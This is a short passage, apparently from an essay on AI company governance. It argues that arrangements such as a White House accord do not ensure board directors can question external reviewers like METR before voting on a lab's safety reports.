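None of these arrangements guarantees that directors meet the reviewers. The White House accord would send auditors' reports to a board committee, but directors may have follow-up questions that the reports don't answer. In the experiments by Friedman and colleagues, numbers made people want more information, which helps a board only if someone can supply it before the vote. METR could have told Anthropic's directors about the missing survey answer in a short meeting, but only if it had reviewed the report before it came out.
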